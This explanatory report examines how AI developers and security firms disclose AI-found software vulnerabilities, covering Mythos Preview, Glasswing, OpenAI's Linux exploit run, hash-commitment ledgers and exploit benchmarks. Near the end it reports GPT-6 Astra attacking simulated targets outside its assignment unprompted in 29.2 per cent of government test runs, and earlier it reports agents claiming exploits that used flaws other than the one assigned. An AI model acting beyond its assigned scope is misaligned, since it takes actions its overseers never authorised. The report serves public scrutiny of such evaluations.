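OpenAI has published comparable figures for a single run on the Linux kernel in mid-October 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that AI agents produced 2,308 candidate bugs within 12 hours. Other agents then reproduced 1,724 of them, about 75 per cent, in 30 hours. Exploits built for the most promising bugs relied on 948 distinct flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of the machine.

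The candidates that the agents failed to reproduce were not necessarily false. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that wrong analysis by the model accounted for just 3 per cent of these failures.

After ten days, 61 of the 948 flaws had patches in the main Linux code and 43 had patches in preparation. Another 299 were being reported and discussed publicly. If outsiders could also see the patches in preparation, 403 flaws (43 per cent) were visible by then and 545 were not. Some of the 61 patches may not have resulted from OpenAI's work, since TechRadar treats those flaws as ones the maintainers had already patched.

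Four per cent of Anthropic's reports had published details after more than seven months. The comparison is unfair to Anthropic in some ways, because a public discussion or a patch reveals less than a full report, and OpenAI supplied a patch for every flaw. The Linux kernel's maintainers also treat AI-found bugs as public, and that rule accounts for much of OpenAI's apparent openness.

For Google, the closest figures cover the 87 flaws that its Big Sleep system reported, 82 of which have been fixed. They include only flaws Google chose to report, so they don't show how many candidate flaws went unreported.

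The Linux run suggests that much of Anthropic's 40-month queue could shrink quickly if agents did the first round of checking. Agents in that run reproduced more flaws in 30 hours than Anthropic's outside firms review in two months. But agents make mistakes that only a careful check reveals. In an early OpenAI run, they claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them used an unknown flaw other than the one assigned. OpenAI has since added an automatic check for this error, but its researchers still review every exploit, patch and severity rating before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers.

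## Why do developers and security firms hide some results and advertise others?

Slow reviews and repairs explain much of the delay in disclosing AI findings, but companies also choose what to announce. On the day it launches a model, a developer can publish an impressive total of flaws found and withhold the details of nearly all of them. Security firms face a similar choice, but often have to let their clients decide.

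### Reasons for a developer to stay silent

The best-documented reason for withholding results is danger to users. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, and Carlini and colleagues wrote that it would be irresponsible to give details. This reason is sound whatever other motives the company has, but it mostly stops applying once users have installed a fix.

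Anthropic's roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing at first worked under confidentiality agreements. The partners had asked for these, according to Tech Brew, citing the Wall Street Journal. A company that lets an outside model search its systems has an obvious interest in keeping their weaknesses private.

Fear of legal trouble is a harder motive to document. Carlini and colleagues examined closed-source software offline and followed the rules of the vendors' bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws. This looks like legal caution, though they don't describe it that way. A developer whose model has broken into someone else's computers has more reason to fear a lawsuit. The break-ins that became public months later are consistent with this motive, but the delay alone doesn't prove it.

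A developer might also stay silent to avoid showing rivals what works. This is an inference, and Anthropic's conduct mostly counts against it. Carlini and colleagues published their method. They had Claude rank each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then gave different files to separate copies of the model with little more than a request to find a vulnerability. A final copy filtered out trivial results. By late May, Anthropic was offering its search tools to qualifying customers on request, and a rival could learn more from those tools than from a list of unpatched flaws.

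The idea that developers hide results for fear of inviting regulation is also an inference. In Glasswing's case, secrecy drew political attention rather than preventing it. Josh Gottheimer, a member of the US Congress, wrote in May that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks.

### Reasons to announce

Sales are the easiest motive to document, because Anthropic tends to publish results and offer products in the same announcement. At the launch, it promised Glasswing participants up to $100 million in free use of the model, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (tokens are the pieces of text AI companies bill by). Its May update, which reported more than ten thousand serious flaws, also promoted Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers. In October, it published a much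 larger total while announcing wider access to its most capable models.

None of this shows that Anthropic exaggerated to win customers. It was turning most customers away at launch because it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. But restricting access can create demand. Tech Brew reported in May that OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI were offering similar models to large organisations, such as European banks, that feared missing out on Mythos. It is not known whether Anthropic foresaw this.

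Influencing policy is another documented motive. Anthropic argued on its launch page that the model's abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI, and said it was discussing those abilities with US officials. Attracting investment and recruiting staff are plausible motives for any AI developer, but here they are only inferences.

The remaining reason to advertise results is to warn defenders. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and Carlini and colleagues called for urgent action across the industry. If that forecast was right, waiting for thousands of patches would have made the warning too late to be useful. That is a good reason to announce early, even though Anthropic also profits from the announcement.

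### The claims of 7 April

On its launch page, Anthropic claimed thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three examples. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The third was a set of Linux flaws that together gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

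The accompanying technical post by Carlini and colleagues was more restrained. The OpenBSD flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely but not take it over, and it was the most critical one the model found there in a thousand runs, which cost just under $20,000 in total. The FFmpeg flaw was not critical, and they thought it would be hard to exploit. They also described a flaw in an unnamed program for running virtual machines, for which the model had failed to build a working exploit. The launch page gave the age of the FFmpeg flaw and the number of tests that had missed it, but not its low danger, so people who read only that page would have got a stronger impression than the technical post supported.

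The claim of thousands was extrapolated from 198 of the model's reports. Security contractors had reviewed these and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of them. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if that rate held for the rest, there would be more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

Within days of the announcement, on 13 April, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in Fortune that Anthropic had caused "an industrywide panic". *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on the blog Schneier on Security, said the announcement came with "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes".

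### Was it marketing?

Critics objected that outsiders could not check the claims and that Anthropic benefited from them. That month, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* emphasized the 198 reviews. Schneier later called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and complained that reporters had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. Garrity, who has tracked the project since April, wrote in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the lack of evidence at the launch made him wonder whether it was "more of an overhyped marketing campaign". His employer sells information about vulnerabilities, so it also benefits from attention to the subject, but others can repeat his counts because they come from public records.

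In Anthropic's launch post, Carlini and colleagues conceded that withholding names and technical details made some of their claims "difficult to verify". They published hash commitments for some of the secret reports and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They also argued that the flaws they could discuss were a lower bound on what would come out over the following months. But the hashes could not help readers in April judge whether the several thousand other flaws were real.

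The sample of 198 findings was not random, because Anthropic sent the most severe ones to its contractors first, so the 89 per cent agreement rate may not hold for the rest. Tom's Hardware criticised the sample's size, but a random sample of 198 with that agreement rate would very probably put the true rate between 85 and 93 per cent, however many thousand flaws remained.

The early reviews had made the model's ratings look more reliable than they were. In May, reviewers confirmed only 62 per cent of its high and critical ratings, or 69 per cent (1,094 of 1,587) if findings that turned out not to be real are left out. The May measure differs slightly from April's, but if anything it is easier to score well on, since a flaw could move from critical to high and still count. Anthropic published May's lower rate in the same update as its headline of ten thousand serious flaws, so few casual readers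 will have noticed the correction.

The claim of thousands held up better, since the flaws that reviewers had confirmed by May came only from open-source software and many candidates were still waiting for review. But nearly all the reviewers worked for firms that Anthropic had hired, and public records confirmed hundreds of serious flaws, not yet thousands. By November Garrity had found 442 CVE records he could attribute to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of all the records published in 2026. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes an earlier version of his list, which contained 300 flaws, 180 of them high or critical.

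Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, which he takes as a sign that the danger was overstated. This is weak evidence, because successful coordinated disclosure would also keep the number low.

The evidence from curl is more awkward for Anthropic. Stenberg signed a contract for access to Mythos Preview, then waited weeks without getting it, according to an excerpt from his blog on the link site bubbles.town. When the model did scan curl, it found one low-severity flaw. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (11 May 2026), Stenberg concluded that the excitement had been "primarily marketing", because he saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

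Many people answered that curl is one of the most carefully examined programs in existence, as Stenberg reports in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). If few flaws are left, even an excellent model will find few. That is fair, but Carlini and colleagues had presented FFmpeg as one of the most thoroughly tested projects in the world to show that the model could find what others had missed. Anyone who counts the model's success in FFmpeg as evidence of its ability also has to count its failure in curl as evidence against it.

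The result was similar in autumn, when the OSS Scanner's reports reached curl in an email with the subject line "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl". Stenberg and his colleagues confirmed only five, so by the curl project's standard the subject line overstated the number ninefold.

Anthropic's announcement served its commercial interests, but its claim about the number of flaws was probably true. Counting flaws can't settle whether Mythos Preview was much better than other models, and Schneier flatly denies that it was. Tests that give several models the same task provide more direct evidence.

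### How Google and OpenAI announced theirs

Unlike the Mythos launch, Google's first announcement about Big Sleep came after the fix, covered only the flaw in SQLite, and included the details. OpenAI disclosed the least in its first statement, a June 2025 post about its disclosure policy. It wrote that its systems had already found zero-day vulnerabilities in other people's software, but gave no number or example, and it listed being "discreet by default" among its principles.

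OpenAI was less discreet in autumn 2026, when it announced that an upcoming model had built exploits for 948 distinct Linux flaws.

| Announcement | The claim | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| Google, November 2024 | One flaw in SQLite | Full details |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Some zero-day flaws | Nothing further |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Thousands of serious flaws | Details of a few, hashes of some others |
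| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Exploits for 948 Linux flaws | Patches or public discussion for up to 403 within ten days |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | At least 129,000 flaws found by partners | Totals from a survey |

What a company discloses depends as much on how many flaws it has found as on the company's character. Google could wait for one flaw to be fixed. A company with thousands of findings has to either announce them without proof or stay silent for months about an ability that may matter to everyone. Google's SQLite post was easy to check, but it revealed little about how often Big Sleep succeeded.

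A company can announce a large total long before it publishes the proof. Most people had formed their opinion of Mythos within a week of its launch. On 2 November, 209 days after the launch, Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed. Even if the "thousands" of serious flaws Anthropic had announced meant only 2,000, and all 217 were serious, the public would have had the details of only 11 per cent of them.

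The delay also protects companies from embarrassment, whether they overstate a total by mistake or on purpose. The evidence against the total appears gradually, in ledgers and maintainers' blogs, long after newspapers have stopped covering the story. Companies therefore have little reason to be careful with the first number.

### What Glasswing's partners found

The partners' findings are the largest body of AI results that the public knows about only as totals. After a month, most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, more than ten thousand in all. A few partners let Anthropic identify them. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's traffic infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version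 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Even a detailed claim can be selective. Anthropic said Cloudflare's team considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers, but the update gives no rate for either. Anthropic also said the model helped an unnamed bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

At first, Project Glasswing partners could share little beyond the programme and passed findings to Anthropic but not to other defenders, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. In May Anthropic loosened the terms. Partners may now tell other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public, provided they follow the usual norms of responsible disclosure. An Anthropic spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had adapted the agreements as the programme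 matured. The Next Web noted that the change did not address the complaint that a few dozen organisations got to use the model before everyone else.

The new terms allowed partners to publish but did not require them to. Five months later, the public had a bigger total but hardly any more detail. On 6 October, Anthropic announced that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that its own open-source scans had found 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total had been rated high or critical so far. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that the partner figures came from only 33 organisations, and CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

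That multiplier may be too high. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had announced on 2 June that about 150 organisations would join the original 50. The 33 that supplied data found 129,000 flaws, or about 3,900 each. For the total to be five times as high, or 645,000, the other 167 or so would have had to find 516,000, about 3,100 each. But most of those organisations joined in June or later and had at most two of the four months to search. The organisations that answered may also have had the most to report. The true total is probably well above 129,000, but the survey is a poor basis for estimating how far above.

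The reported figure is plausible. The OpenBSD search cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. At $20,000 each, $100 million in credits would buy 5,000 such searches, which would yield 180,000 findings at 36 per search. This is only a rough check, since not every finding is a verified flaw and ordinary company software probably contains more mistakes than OpenBSD. It is also unclear what the partners meant by "verified". Each partner probably applied its own standard, so a bug that curl's maintainers would dismiss might count at one company and not at another.

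### Why many of these findings may never appear

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the 129,000 as flaws in the partners' own systems. Companies have less reason to publish these than flaws in products they sell. A company that finds a flaw in an operating system it sells has to get an update to its customers, and will usually tell them why. But a bank can repair its payment system overnight without anyone outside having to install anything. Cloud companies can do the same with their own services, which helps explain why they often fix flaws in them without a CVE number.

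Anthropic's partners face no deadline to publish their findings, because Anthropic's disclosure policy covers only the flaws it finds itself. Anthropic also could not easily publish the findings for them. It had to survey the partners to get a total, which suggests that it does not have a full record of what they found.

By October, Anthropic and its surveyed partners had counted about 300 flaws for every one of Garrity's 442 records. The rest will include flaws that are unrepaired, flaws in private systems, and flaws that have public records with no mention of Claude. Outsiders can't tell how many belong to each group.

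Punto Informatico reports more than 9,300 patches so far for the combined total of flaws. If each patch repaired one flaw, about 7 per cent of the flaws had been fixed. There is still a good reason to keep the unrepaired flaws secret. Once a flaw in a company's private systems is repaired, the remaining reasons for secrecy are mostly embarrassment, the work of writing it up and the fact that no one can require the company to disclose it.

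### Findings that belong to a client

Security firms have their own reasons to keep results private. A penetration test report normally goes to the client who paid for it, and the client wants to fix the problems without advertising them. Private bug-bounty programmes, which admit only invited researchers, probably work similarly, because the company that pays for a report can require silence. The number of AI-found flaws in such reports is unknown, but it is safe to infer that there are some, since Anthropic has created a level of access called Red Team Access specifically for authorised penetration testing and simulated attacks.

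The rules for that access also affect who can report a model's failures. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten simulated cyber operations. Under Defense Access, the lowest of Anthropic's three levels for approved users, safeguards blocked 46 of the 50 attempts and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, the safeguards blocked none and the model completed 34. But individual researchers can't get Red Team Access, according to Help Net Security, so an independent academic willing to publish the model's failures can measure little besides the safeguards. The firms that can measure the model's full ability have clients to protect and services to sell.

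Confidentiality may further restrict what companies in the programme publish. Reclaim Security, one of these companies, writes that it operates under Anthropic's confidentiality requirements, but it does not say whether these would stop a member from publishing how often Claude failed.

Government work is likely to stay private as well. The Next Web reports that the Pentagon has been using Mythos to find and repair flaws across the US government. A government has strong reasons not to publish weaknesses in its own networks, even old ones.

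### Start-ups that publish their successes

Some security firms do publish results, and finding a flaw in a famous program is excellent advertising for a young company. AISLE announced that it had found six curl flaws after OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had found none. SnipVote's *Six curl CVEs after OpenAI and Anthropic came back with zero* (2026) repeated the claim in September. Stenberg had credited Mythos with one flaw in May, so the zero presumably refers to another scan. To judge the comparison, a reader would need to know how long each system searched, which version of curl it examined, how many false reports it produced, and how many other projects AISLE scanned without success.

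A company's claim that its system found flaws its rivals missed is weak evidence that the system is better, even when the claim is true. Suppose a program contains 50 flaws, and three equally good systems each have an independent 20 per cent chance of finding any one of them. The chance that the first system finds a given flaw and the other two miss it is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 12.8 per cent. On average, each system would therefore find about six flaws that both its rivals missed. All three companies could truthfully announce this, and each announcement would make that company's system look superior.

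Anthropic's May update advertises Mythos Preview by quoting XBOW, a start-up that sells automated security testing. XBOW called the model a "significant step up over all existing models" on its own benchmark for attacks on websites, and also praised its precision. The update gives no score or count of failures for either remark. XBOW's product depends on AI models, so the firm benefits when people believe that those models have improved.

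Publishing only some results can mislead the public even when firms are honest. A company that scans 200 projects and finds serious flaws in ten has reason to publicize those ten, since few people would read about the other 190. But an outsider would need to know about those 190 to estimate how often the system succeeds.

### Whose results reach the public

Open-source targets dominate the public record partly because their repairs are visible and partly because nobody has the right to keep them secret. The published cases repeatedly name curl, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel, while the 129,000 flaws in partners' systems are reported only as a total. The published cases therefore can't show whether AI systems are better or worse at attacking a bank's private software than at finding flaws in public code. A model can always read an open-source program's code and may well have seen it during training,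 while an attacker outside a company often has neither advantage against the company's private software.

The firms that publish the most results have a model, a scanner or a security service to sell. A hospital that uses Claude to repair its own systems gains nothing by announcing it, and a criminal who uses a model to break in has good reason to hide it. Critics have interests too. AISLE, for example, advertises itself when it disparages a larger competitor. Maintainers such as Stenberg are useful sources because they publish both the good and bad reports they receive and have no competing product to promote.

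Publishing only some successes and no failures makes the number of findings look too low and the success rate look too high. Suppose AI systems make 1,000 attempts to find a serious flaw, 100 succeed, and companies publish 20 of the successes and none of the failures. Someone who relies on the published results will count only a fifth of the successes. They may also conclude that the systems nearly always succeed, when they fail nine times out of ten.

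## What can outsiders check before the details are released?

Companies can offer some evidence about a flaw before anyone has fixed it. Anthropic publishes digital fingerprints of its secret reports, and Google's Project Zero names the products in which it has found flaws. Developers and outside testers can also try a model on old flaws or simulated networks, where there is much less to keep secret.

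### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string called a hash. The same document always gives the same hash, and changing a single character almost certainly gives a different one. A toy version numbers the letters from a = 1 to z = 26 and starts with the number of a word's first letter. For each further letter, it multiplies the running total by 31, adds the letter's number and keeps only the last three digits. The running totals for "width" are 23, 722, 386, 986 and 574, so its hash is 574.

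Suppose a finder discovers the wrongly calculated picture width from the earlier example. They publish the number 574 today and the word "width" after the fix. Anyone can then repeat the sums on "width" and get 574. If the finder substituted "depth", the result would be 043.

The toy version has only 1,000 possible results and is easy to cheat. The finder could look for another word that gives 574, and an attacker could try every word in a dictionary until one matched. Anthropic uses the SHA-3-512 function, which has about 10^154 possible results. Nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same hash. An attacker could still guess a very short document, but is unlikely to guess a full report on a flaw.

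Anthropic describes a procedure with four steps:

1. It writes the finding as a document in a fixed format, with the fields in sorted order and no spaces between them.
2. It computes the document's SHA-3-512 hash.
3. It publishes the hash in its ledger.
4. When the disclosure window closes, it releases the document, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare.

A much shortened document for the picture library might read `{"found":"2026-03-01","project":"picturelib","title":"width overflow"}`. The format has to be fixed because one extra space would change the hash. The real documents also have fields for the code version, the location of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings. Another field holds a hash of the file that demonstrates the flaw, so outsiders can check that file too if Anthropic releases it.

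### What a matching hash proves

A match proves that the document existed in exactly this form when Anthropic published the hash, but not that its contents are true. Carlini and colleagues, who published 15 hashes with the Mythos Preview announcement, noted that the files behind them "could be empty". The sealed document for the FreeBSD file-server flaw gives a discovery date later than the report to FreeBSD, and a matching hash shows only that this mistake was already in the document when the hash was published.

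To learn whether a flaw is real, someone has to follow the released steps on the right version of the code. Its severity is still a matter of judgement, but the sealed ratings make it harder to change the original rating unnoticed. If an outside firm later changes its rating, Anthropic shows the old and new ones together. A match also can't show that the flaw was new, since somebody else may have found it first.

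A matching hash also doesn't show that an AI found the flaw, because the hash would be the same if a person had found it and written the same document. The fields Anthropic lists do not include the model's name or how much human help it had.

Some documents commit the finder to very little, because Anthropic leaves a field empty if it doesn't know the contents or chooses not to commit to them. The document for the wolfSSL signature flaw has no technical description, but the flaw's title in Anthropic's ledger names the faulty function and the two values that defeat it. An expert could probably repeat the attack from that title. A document with little beyond a title like "Stack-buffer-overflow in libreoffice", which is also in the ledger, would fit many different memory errors in that office program.

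### Many commitments, few revelations

A finder could also commit to a large number of guesses and reveal only the good ones. Suppose a company publishes hashes of 1,000 documents, 50 of which describe real flaws, and releases only those 50. Each released document matches its hash, so the company seems never to be wrong. An outsider who counts the other 950 hashes sees that it was right 5 per cent of the time.

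Anthropic's rules make such a count possible, because under them the company never removes a hash and marks the commitments it withdraws. Its ledger had 1,611 entries on 23 May, the day after its launch, and outsiders with a copy from that day can test the company's promise by checking that all of them are still there.

The number of withdrawn entries gives only a rough upper limit on the number of false findings. In November the ledger had 419 withdrawn entries and 217 marked as fixed. If every withdrawn entry were a false finding, 66 per cent of these 636 findings would be false. The true share is probably much lower, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the flaw was already known or when an edit gives the document a new hash. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart when an entry is withdrawn before its details are released, because it shows only a hash and a date.

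Entries that Anthropic has neither revealed nor withdrawn need watching too, because their status can change late. In early September, Garrity counted two duplicates among 2,736 entries. By November, 1,654 of 7,349 entries were duplicates. An outsider in September could not have known how many of the sealed entries repeated one another.

Counting hashes also leaves out every candidate bug that Anthropic rejected before committing to it. In April, a post on Schneier on Security described what outsiders had seen as "a highlight reel of spectacular successes" and said they didn't know how many false alarms the model raised. The post cited research in which similar models caught nearly every real bug but also reported plausible but nonexistent flaws in code that was already correct. To show the number of false alarms with hashes, Anthropic would have to publish one for every candidate before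 anyone examined it.

### Dates earlier than the hash

A hash can prove a date only if outsiders could see it on that date. In May Anthropic said its ledger could prove a finding's "existence and commitment date". In an earlier version of its *Disclosure ledger*, Anthropic promised to publish a hash "immediately" after an outside firm had validated the finding. By November it had weakened the claim. Anthropic now warns that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it.

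A hash can appear in the ledger long after its recorded date. Anthropic's records date the hash for the FreeBSD file-server flaw to 20 March, but the ledger opened 63 days later, on 22 May. Garrity found no updates between the launch and late August, so a hash dated 23 May might not have appeared until 26 August, 95 days later.

A dishonest finder could exploit this. If a rival published a flaw on 1 July, the finder could write a report on it the next day, compute the hash and list the hash in August with a date of 20 June. The report would match its hash, and the finder would appear to have been first. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this, and the company openly acknowledges the weakness.

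Outsiders should therefore count the wait from the first day an independent person saw the hash. Anthropic publishes a checksum with each dated snapshot of its dashboard, which helps if someone outside the company keeps a copy. Posting each new hash immediately to a public mailing list that Anthropic doesn't control would be better.

### Google's list of reported flaws

Since 29 July 2025, Google's Project Zero has published a notice about a week after reporting a flaw, as part of its Reporting Transparency trial. The notice names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. It leaves out technical details and anything else that would materially help someone find the flaw. Willis wrote that the main aim was to alert companies that build the affected component into their own products. The trial also covers Big Sleep, which has a separate public tracker.

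The first list had six flaws, according to The Record's *Google Project Zero to publicly announce bugs within a week of reporting them*. Two were in Windows, one was in a Dolby decoder and three were in BigWave, apparently an internal Google product. Project Zero's later updates show that the BigWave flaws took 199 to 201 days to fix, more than twice the time the team allows. Outsiders could see that Google had missed its own researchers' deadline, even though they didn't know what the flaws were.

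Outsiders can also use published dates to find errors. The same list gives a fix time of 98 days for a Pixel 10 flaw reported on 3 December 2025 and fixed on 3 March 2026. Those dates are 90 days apart, so either the fix time or one of the dates is wrong. If the dates are right, Google met the deadline.

In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Schneier had "mixed feelings" about the policy. He welcomed the extra pressure on vendors but worried that a notice without a severity rating could cause needless panic. He also objected that Google is not neutral, because it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. A reader replied that half the listed flaws were in Google's own products. That was true of the first six, but by March 2026 the share had fallen to eight of 39, or about a fifth. The reply is still partly right, since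 Google applies the rule to itself, but most of the unwelcome attention goes to other companies.

Project Zero's list has no column for how it found a flaw, so readers can't tell whether a researcher used a model. Flaws on Big Sleep's separate tracker are easier to attribute to AI, but the tracker doesn't show how many attempts failed or how much human help the system had. Outsiders can learn from Anthropic's sealed entries that Claude was involved, but not which product has the flaw. A finder could publish the product's name and whether AI was involved, along with a hash of the full report, within a week.

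### Tests on flaws that already have a fix

A developer can also demonstrate a model's ability on old flaws. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable and tried to use them to take full control of the machine, succeeding in more than half of its attempts. Because the patches were over a year old, the researchers could explain two of the exploits in detail on the day they announced the model. They picked the two they thought best showed its abilities.

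A model tested on old flaws may remember the answer. In a few cases, Mythos Preview referred to published guides to exploiting the flaw it was working on. Largely for this reason, Carlini and colleagues preferred to test it on unknown flaws, but outsiders then had to wait for the details.

Public benchmarks, which set several models the same tasks, were little help at first. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), none was hard enough when Anthropic announced the model in April. Two harder ones appeared within weeks. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 old flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. Each model tested receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch, and software scores its exploit. ExploitGym, built by several universities, has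 898 tasks, each with a two-hour limit, and its standard form switches off some of the usual defences.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a test closer to a real attack. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model had to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
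|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, full control of V8 | 21 of 41 flaws | None |
| ExploitGym, success with the intended flaw | 157 of 898 tasks | 15 of 898 tasks |
| AISI's simulated network, average progress | 22 of 32 steps | 16 of 32 steps |

These results are better evidence that Mythos Preview was a real advance than a count of flaws is, because they include failures and compare it with Opus 4.6 on the same tasks. The size of the advance depends on the test. Mythos Preview succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym but got only 1.4 times as far through AISI's network. One other model could also frequently exploit the Linux kernel on ExploitGym.

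### When the results came out

The table counts from 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's staff could first use Mythos Preview.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | Days since 24 February |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | The announcement, 15 hashes and two exploits for old Linux flaws | 42 |
| April | AISI's results | 42 to 65 |
| 8 May | METR's estimate | 73 |
| 22 May | Results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and Anthropic's ledger | 87 |

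METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours the task would take a skilled human. METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. It had tested the model in March, before the public knew the model existed. Many of Anthropic's partner companies had also been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

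OpenAI warned the public before it released GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the model had a critical level of cyber ability. It confirmed that level on 1 September and began the rollout two days later. AISI published its results on 28 September, 52 days after the first warning, whereas its results for Mythos Preview came at most 23 days after that model was announced. The total wait for Astra can't be calculated without the date when OpenAI's staff could first use the model.

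The later results showed that Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, without anyone asking it to, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A list of flaws would not have shown this behaviour. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards for the test.

### How far tests can stand in for real findings

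A benchmark often covers only part of an attack. In ExploitBench the model starts with the patch, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. A model's chance of breaking into unfamiliar software is the chance of finding a usable flaw multiplied by the chance of exploiting it. Mythos Preview exploited 21 of 41 flaws, or 51 per cent. If it found a usable flaw in one program out of ten, it would break into about 5 per cent of programs.

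AISI's network was also easier than many real ones. It had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. The model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

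Other features of the tests make a model look weaker than it is. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. Tests also become too easy as models improve, so the strongest models are the hardest to measure.

Tests of this kind can show early that a model has an ability and roughly how it compares with other models, but not how many serious flaws remain in the software people use. That number depends on the software as much as the model. The low yield from curl, for example, would have been hard to predict from any score in the table.

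### What outside evaluators may publish

Evaluators have little safety reason to withhold a score on old flaws or an invented network, because it gives attackers no new target. They can also publish failures. AISI reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, of industrial equipment. AISI said this didn't prove the model was bad at such attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first.

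Running a benchmark can sometimes uncover an undisclosed flaw. Mythos Preview solved another 69 ExploitGym tasks by using a flaw other than the intended one. If such a flaw still exists in current software, the evaluator has to report it privately and withhold the details, as any other finder would.

Evaluators also depend on the developer for access. Anthropic ran the ExploitBench tests on its own models and sent the transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified the results. This check is useful but weaker than a test outsiders run themselves. Cheng and colleagues released the tasks and software for a third benchmark, which tests attacks on digital contracts that hold money, so anyone can repeat it with any model they can use.

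Companies with access to a model may have less freedom to publish than a government institute. Under Glasswing's looser terms, partners can share the flaws they find, but it is unclear whether they can also publish how often the model failed. Developers could settle this by publishing the terms of access with the results.

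## Do findings stay secret until the deadline?

Evaluators can publish results on old flaws immediately, but the details of a new flaw are supposed to stay private until a fix or the deadline. Sometimes they come out sooner. Someone else may find and publish the flaw, a released patch may reveal it, or a person who knows about it in confidence may leak it.

Leaks are the least documented of these. The risk grows with the number of people who know. If a finder warns 50 companies in advance and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 per cent. The best-known leak of secret flaws came from a government stockpile rather than an embargo, when a group called the Shadow Brokers released the US National Security Agency's hacking tools, including one that made the WannaCry worm possible. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) note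 in *Taking Stock* that outsiders had already found only one of the five serious flaws in that leak. None of the 2026 cases below is known to involve an insider.

### Rediscovery before AI

An embargoed flaw is more likely to stay secret until the deadline if people rarely find the same flaws. In 2017, years before language models could search for flaws, two teams published estimates of how often different people find the same one.

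Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, used data that the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, had obtained on more than 200 exploits. A private group of researchers had collected the exploits between 2002 and 2016, and over half of the flaws behind them were still publicly unknown. In a given stockpile, other people found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws within a year. Over the full 14 years, the figure was 40 per cent, according to The Intercept (2017).

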